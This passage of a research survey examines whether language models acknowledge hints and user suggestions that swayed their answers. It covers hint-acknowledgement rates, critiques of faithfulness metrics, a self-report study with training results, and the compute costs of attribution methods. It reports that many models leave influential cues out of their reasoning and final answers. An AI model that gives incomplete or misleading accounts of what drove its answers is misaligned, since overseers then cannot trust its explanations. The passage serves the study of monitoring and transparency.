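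The low acknowledgement rate for the supposed earlier answer may partly come from switches that the hint didn't cause, where there was no influence to acknowledge. If 3% of all answers changed to the hinted option by chance, which is within the range Chua and Evans found, this would account for about 180 of the 650 switches. Excluding them would raise the rate from 35.5% to about 49%, assuming that none of those 180 responses mentioned the hint.

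The share of cases in which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to model size. A user who sees only the final answer would miss most mentions of the hint. A keyword count found hint-related words in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but in only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

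### Can reasoning be faithful without mentioning the hint?

Zaman and Srivastava object to calling reasoning unfaithful just because it leaves out the hint. A short text can't report everything that influenced a computation, so reasoning that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than false. In their own experiments, at least 80% of the answers that followed a hint came with reasoning that didn't mention it. To check whether that reasoning affected the answer, they replaced it with three dots. This changed more than 20% of answers in many settings, and up to 60%. In another test, they altered the model's weights to make it unlearn individual reasoning steps. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the reasoning chains that they could test contained a step whose unlearning changed the answer.

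These results are good evidence that such reasoning isn't always produced to justify an answer already chosen, but they don't show that it reliably reveals cues. Sentence 2 in the photosynthesis example would pass both tests if the answer depended on it, but a reader would learn nothing about the professor from it.

The argument from repeated sampling is weaker. Zaman and Srivastava generated 128 responses per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k responses would mention the hint, among those that followed it. With n such responses, of which c mention the hint, the estimate is

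1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

When Gemma 3 4B was given a professor's hint, at least one of 16 sampled responses (k = 16) mentioned the hint in nearly 90% of cases. This has been taken as a sign that the model's reasoning is usually incomplete instead of unfaithful. But the percentage rises with k as long as responses sometimes mention the hint. If each response had an independent 10% chance of mentioning it, at least one of 16 would do so 81% of the time, even though 90% of responses would still leave it out.

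The model that judged whether a response mentioned the hint was also inaccurate, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31% against the researchers' labels. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the tests with dots and unlearning on responses that contained none of the hint's words and reported the same findings.

### Asking the model what it relied on

A model that always names the professor isn't informative either, because it would do so even when it had chosen A for other reasons. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) therefore count two kinds of error: leaving out information that changed the answer, and naming information that didn't.

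The researchers ended their prompts by asking the model to add a line stating which of the supplied information its answer relied on, or "none". To test whether a suggestion had influenced the answer, they removed the information and asked the question four more times. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with it and at most once in the four attempts without it. They counted it as not influential if the model rejected the suggestion, or gave the suggested answer at least three times without it. If the model followed the suggestion but also gave that answer twice without it, they left the case unscored.

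The table shows some results for 1,708 trivia and misconception questions, each of which included a user's suggestion. Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates, the share of influential suggestions that the model named and the share of other suggestions that it left out, so guessing scores 0.50.

| Model | Named the suggestion when it was influential | Named it when it wasn't | Balanced accuracy |
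|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 6% | 1% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 68% | 10% | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 56% | 19% | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained | 74% | 12% | 0.81 |

When a suggestion changed their answer, nine of the eleven frontier models mentioned it at most 31% of the time. GPT-5 mini mentioned suggestions far more often, but at nearly the same rate whether or not they had changed its answer.

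CREDIT trained the models on their own responses. It kept the reasoning and the answer, and rewrote only the last line to match the results of the four repetitions. Training a model to acknowledge the suggestion in its reasoning did not have the same effect. On a smaller test set, Qwen3-8B trained this way had a balanced accuracy of 0.74 in its reasoning but 0.50 in its final answer.

The task is harder than the headline scores suggest. A simple rule that names the suggestion whenever the answer agrees with it scores 0.76 to 0.89, mainly because models rarely give the suggested wrong answer on their own. When the answer does agree with the suggestion, it is harder to tell whether the model would have given that answer without the suggestion. On these cases, training raised balanced accuracy from 0.52 to 0.74 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.61 to 0.75 for Qwen3-14B, but many errors remain.

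Training to report a cue's influence also transferred only partly to other sources. After training on user suggestions, retrieved passages, search results and another AI's answers, Qwen3-8B got better at reporting the influence of claims of expertise, which were not in its training data, but barely improved on notes in the system prompt. Training on user suggestions alone lowered its balanced accuracy at reporting the influence of search results from 0.72 to 0.53.

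Four repetitions also give only a coarse measure of influence. Suppose a suggestion raises the probability of an answer from 40% to 60%, and the model gives that answer. The rule would label the suggestion influential 48% of the time and not influential 18% of the time, and would otherwise leave it unscored. Like leave-one-out, the rule can miss both hints when two are redundant.

Zhou and colleagues tested mainly short-answer questions, and every piece of supplied information pointed to a known answer. An option's length or position isn't "information given to you" in the ordinary sense, so the experiments give no reason to expect that a model would report picking carbon dioxide because of its long name.

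### Access and cost

The methods require very different amounts of computation. The table's figures are for a hypothetical ten-line prompt and a reasoning chain of 40 sentences and 2,000 tokens. In *Lie to Me*, the models' median reasoning lengths ranged from 827 to 3,818 tokens. The figures for the attribution graph and resampling are rough calculations.

| Approach | Access | Cost for one item |
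|---|---|---|
| Attribution graph with sentence deletion | Full reasoning and the probabilities of its tokens | About 50 passes over existing text |
| Attribution graph with integrated gradients, 20 steps | Weights | About 800 forward and backward passes |
| AT2 | Weights | Less than one pass, after about 64,000 for training |
| Full reruns, 100 with the hint and 100 without | Final answers | 200 responses, or 400,000 tokens |
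| Resampling after every sentence, 100 times each | Ability to continue a partial chain | 4,000 continuations, or about 4 million tokens |
| Self-report | Final answer | One response |

Sentence deletion needs fewer runs than resampling, and each run takes much less compute time because the model processes all the tokens of an existing text together instead of generating new ones one at a time. Macar and colleagues name compute as the main limitation of resampling and consider the method better suited to offline analysis than to monitoring a model in use. An analyst could avoid most of the computation by resampling only after every fifth sentence, or only around the sentences that AT2 scores highly.

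If a provider hides the reasoning or returns only a summary, researchers outside the company can use only self-report and full reruns. Self-report takes almost no extra computation, but the frontier models that Zhou and colleagues tested were poor at it, and training a model to do better requires access to its weights. To test a suspected hint, researchers therefore have to rerun the question with and without it. Five responses per item are enough to apply Zhou and colleagues' rule across a benchmark. Measuring smaller effects takes hundreds of runs, which the analyst can reserve for the items that matter most.
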